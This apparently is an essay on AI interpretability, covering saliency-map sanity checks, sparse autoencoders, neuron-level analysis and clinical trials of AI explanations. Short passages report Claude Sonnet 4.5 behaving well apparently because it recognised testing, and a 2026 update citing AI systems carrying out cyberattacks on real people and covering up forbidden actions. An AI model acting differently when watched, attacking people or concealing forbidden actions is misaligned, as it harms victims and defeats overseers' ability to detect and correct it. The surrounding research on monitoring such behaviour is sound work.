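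Lipton distinguished understanding how a model works (transparency) from accounting for an output afterwards (post-hoc explanation). *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) explains that a model is transparent as a whole if a person can follow all of it, and transparent in its parts if every input and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

Lipton questioned the common claim that models that add up weighted facts are interpretable and neural networks are not. Suppose the council's clinic sorts callers with a points system. Chest pain and breathlessness count two points each, being over 65 counts one, and anyone with three or more points sees a doctor that day. A nurse can work this out in her head. If the system added up 5,000 weighted facts about each caller, it would still be simple arithmetic, but she could no longer check it.

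Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand from the start. An explanation added to a black box can misdescribe the model, a risk that a points system avoids because its rules are the explanation. Rudin thought the habit of adding explanations to black boxes was likely to perpetuate bad practice.

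Rudin's argument resembles Robert Rundstrom's question about whether people should make some decisions without GIS, since she was asking buyers to refuse a whole class of product. Her argument is strong where a few recorded facts decide a case, but it is much less useful to someone who has to investigate a large language model that a company has already released.

### The randomisation test

Most explanations of image models are saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model. Researchers often judged them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a group mostly at Google Brain proposed a stricter test:

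1. Take a trained image classifier and make a saliency map for one picture, such as a bird.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make a new map for the same picture.
3. Continue down through the network, one block at a time, until nothing it learned remains.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with measures of similarity.

A map that describes what a model learned should change as random weights replace the learned ones. Suppose a model's score is 3*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels. The gradient method measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, so its map is (3, 1). If random weights turn the score into −2*a* + 5*b*, the map becomes (−2, 5). A method that gives the same map for both models can't be describing their weights.

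| Method | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | The maps changed, so the methods passed |
| Guided BackProp, Guided GradCAM | The maps barely changed, so the methods failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The maps looked similar, but which pixels counted for or against the answer soon became random |

The methods that failed produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. A doctor who saw a crisp outline of a lung might conclude that the model had examined the lung, although an edge detector would have drawn a similar outline.

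Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95 percent of them, but a network trained this way does no better than chance on new pictures. The Guided BackProp map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after somebody shuffled the diagnoses in the training data, it would not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

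The test has critics too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the pictures used. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. The researchers therefore built pictures with multiple objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object in these pictures, and its maps for a trained network looked different from its maps for a random one.

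So a method that fails the original test can still be useful for some tasks. But a hospital can't usually rearrange its X-rays to suit the method, and it rarely knows what the correct map would look like. Passing the test is also not enough, because a map can depend on the model and still mislead its reader.

### Two communities and one word

From about 2020, much of the excitement moved to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal computations. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found that people used "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrowest technical sense requires a causal claim, for example that switching off one part of the model changes its answer. A broader technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also mean a particular movement of researchers, or the whole field of interpretability.

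Researchers in language processing had been examining the insides of models for years when the mechanistic interpretability movement grew up alongside them. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), they accused the newcomers of "rediscovering" methods already used in language processing, and the newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes the clash as productive in the end, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the confused meanings of "mechanistic" to a divide that they still consider critical.

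Geographers had argued in the 1990s over whether GIS was a tool or a science, and there too the name affected who got credit. But the two interpretability communities had more in common than Pickles and a council analyst did. Both wrote code and studied the same kinds of model, so either could rerun the other's experiments.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A single neuron in a network can respond to unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of studying a network through its neurons, the units that each compute one number from their inputs. One famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

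A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the numbers representing the model's activity at one point and rewrites them as a combination of a few items from a long list of candidate concepts. It then rebuilds the original numbers from that combination, though never exactly.

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated the effect of this inexactness in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). By his estimate, a language model with one of the best autoencoders inserted usually predicted text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside the field didn't realise this, partly because of how researchers reported their results.

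Suppose a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, is 2.0. It rises to 10 if researchers blank out one layer, and to 2.4 if they replace the layer's output with the autoencoder's copy. The autoencoder has then recovered 7.6 points of the 8-point increase, or 95 percent. But the rise from 2.0 to 2.4 could be a large setback, because the last small improvements in loss take the most computing power. Another researcher, Leo Gao, replied to Bushnaq that this way of scoring gives misleadingly large numbers.

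Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then largely moved on. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that they had tracked how closely an autoencoder's copy of the model's activity matched the original without knowing how close was close enough. They learned more by comparing autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. For example, a detector built from an autoencoder's concepts mostly coped no better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, a small classifier trained directly on the model's activity, though they had expected it to. Autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

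Their main example of a simple method that worked comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

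The 8 percent is uncertain, because changing a model's activity might cause some bad behaviour as well as reveal it. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such experiments. Even so, a company that had trusted the 0 percent would have been badly misled.

By then Neel Nanda, who led the team, had become much more pessimistic about the original goal. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reported in 2025 that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". His team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, tries the simplest method first, and develops a new one only if that fails. The team also found no sign that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough to replace the most capable models, which makes it harder to extend Rudin's advice to the most capable ones.

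Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to explain a network completely by breaking it into parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

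Researchers on these teams have published much of the strongest criticism of their own work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, lists the field's unsolved problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) examines when mechanistic analysis is necessary and when a simpler method would do. GIS researchers took far longer to ask such questions about their own work.

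### A return to single neurons

While some teams were giving up on a full explanation, others began to suspect that the problem was easier than it had seemed. In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers could trace a language model's computations through its own neurons with about as few parts as they would need using an autoencoder's concepts.

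Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, went further in October. He had helped find the 2019 example that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), he says that he and his colleague Chris Olah misread the example, since no later part of the network reassembled the car feature.

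He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. The models and the measure have changed since then, so the gap exaggerates how much clearer neurons have become.

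The 90 percent also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth into neighbouring territory, but a stricter judge might count two jobs. Someone has to decide where a concept ends, much as the council's analyst has to decide where the sacred hillside ends. Cammarata admits that the figure depends on that decision, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

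His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested part of it in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. A description such as "Colorado" should be enough to tell a passage about Denver from a recipe, but it might not be enough to tell that passage from one about Utah.

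An independent check on 23 open models gave a more mixed result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and counted the neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore take much more work to interpret, even though they need a smaller share of their neurons.

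Anthropic published its own results in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron responds to two subjects with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

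*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested whether neurons were useful. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge had hidden it instead of removing it. For a developer who wants only to detect harmful text, a trained classifier is probably still the better choice.

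testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether it applies to their private models. Even Anthropic's two papers used open models in their main examples. This makes the results easier for outsiders to repeat, but leaves open how far they hold for Claude.

### Explanations in hospitals

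Medicine is the best-studied case of domain adoption because researchers there have tested how explanations affect the people who use them. Hospitals have adopted some AI systems already, although Dario Amodei has argued that people's inability to see inside such systems keeps them out of safety-critical work. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside imaging. Fifteen did not mention explainability, and none of the 20 tested whether an explanation affected a clinician's decision.

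The most informative trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), did test this. It recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They judged two cases without AI first, to measure their baseline accuracy. Six more cases included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see image-based explanations of the predictions.

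| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model's explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

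Clinicians using the biased model did 2.3 points better if they saw the explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful benefit is still possible, but full protection is very unlikely. The clinicians were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were answering an online survey instead of treating patients. People with more training in AI might have understood the maps better.

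Later studies suggest that explanations mostly make people more willing to follow advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly on their own and 82.6 percent with a language model. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92 percent of the time without a citation but 35 percent with one.

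Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the model. Call the cases in which only the model is right *R*, and those in which only the physician is right *W*. With citations, physicians gain 0.77*R* correct answers and lose 0.65*W*. Without them, they gain 0.34*R* and lose 0.08*W*. Citations therefore do more good than harm only if

*0.43R > 0.57W,*

which means that *R* has to be at least a third larger than *W*. A good model will easily manage this. A biased one may not, and the physician can't tell which kind she has. The figures may also exaggerate the effect of citations, because the study compared answers that happened to have good citations with answers that did not, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

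*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a controlled experiment on AI advice, found a smaller effect of the same kind. Explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) as without them (40.0 percent).

Saliency maps have done little better in brain imaging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a saliency map, but this second gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about one in six, as having a low risk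 of bias.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), however, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians overall, counting both the good advice they accepted and the bad advice they rejected. The review also lists that study among three that reported problems such as over-reliance. Experience may also matter. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations of skin diagnoses made laypeople more likely to follow an AI system automatically, while experienced doctors resisted its mistakes better.

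Researchers could learn more by applying the randomisation test to readers. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. The team that built a system for setting insulin doses shuffled the reasons attached to its advice in ten cases, without telling the physicians that the reasons were false. If doctors in a larger trial became just as confident after reading shuffled reasons as real ones, the content of the reasons could not be what persuaded them.

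### The duty to explain

Regulators had meanwhile come to expect explanations. Jabbour and colleagues ran their trial partly because recent guidance had called for explanations to protect against models' errors, although nobody had shown that explanations did so.

The clinical paper *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) states that the European Union's AI Act will require any AI system used in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. The Act's requirements are narrower. Developers must make high-risk systems clear enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. People seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions also have a right to an explanation of the system's role from the organisation that made the decision.

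Such a right could help someone the clinic turned away work out what to contest. It doesn't require the explanation to improve anyone's judgement, so a hospital could probably comply with maps like those in Jabbour's trial. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues for more effort on verification, or checking whether the output is right. For the clinic's telephone model, that might mean following up a sample of callers it had told to wait.

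### A use in science

Scientists can often verify an explanation more easily than a doctor can with a patient waiting. In January 2026 Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. A biomarker is a measurable sign of disease. In work like this, researchers try to find out which signs a model uses to recognise a disease, in case the signs include one that people have missed.

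Lipton had named this as one of the reasons people wanted interpretability. Mistakes also do less harm in this use, because researchers can test a proposed biomarker on new patients before anyone relies on it. If the explanation was wrong, they have wasted a study. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in promoting such results, but other laboratories can check a biomarker without trusting Goodfire or understanding its model.

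Companies have found more routine uses too. In October 2025 Goodfire described how the Japanese company Rakuten was using sparse autoencoders to detect personal information. Google DeepMind had already decided to put less work into the technique. Both decisions may have been sensible, since a tool that doesn't give researchers the complete explanation they wanted can still do one narrow job well enough.

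### What users learn and who answers for mistakes

GISCI's rules call for a source and date on every data set, but a saliency map usually comes with no similar record, so a doctor looking at one cannot see whether the method behind it passed the randomisation test. Someone could measure how widely the warning reached medical researchers by checking how many of the medical papers since 2018 that use Guided BackProp mention that it failed the test.

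Critics' findings lose their context too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy among clinicians who saw a biased model with explanations, but leaves out the 11.3-point fall among those who saw the same model without them. A reader could easily conclude that the explanations caused the harm, but the trial found that they failed to prevent it.

Responsibility is somewhat clearer in medicine than in GIS, because doctors need a licence and most GIS analysts don't. But as many people contribute to an AI diagnosis as to the council's overlay. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, and the last is whether the vendor, the hospital or the clinician is accountable when it fails. The guide recommends settling this before anyone uses the tool. Michael Curry asked much the same question about GIS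 in the 1990s. A hospital can at least write the answer into its contract with the vendor.

Users have influenced research most where they worked on it directly. Jabbour's team included both computer scientists and clinicians, and it measured diagnoses where many computer scientists would have measured the quality of the maps. But the users on the team were clinicians. Patients, whose position is closer to that of the families near the spring, appeared in the trial only as case descriptions.

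At the AI companies, the most important users of interpretability are the safety staff. Lindsey's team changed its priorities because colleagues needed to investigate incidents and monitor new models. Nanda's team changed its priorities because its methods were not helping enough with safety. Eric Sheppard argued in 1995 that large institutions finance the kinds of GIS that meet their needs. The same is probably true of interpretability, although one of those needs is to find out what has gone wrong with the institution's own product.
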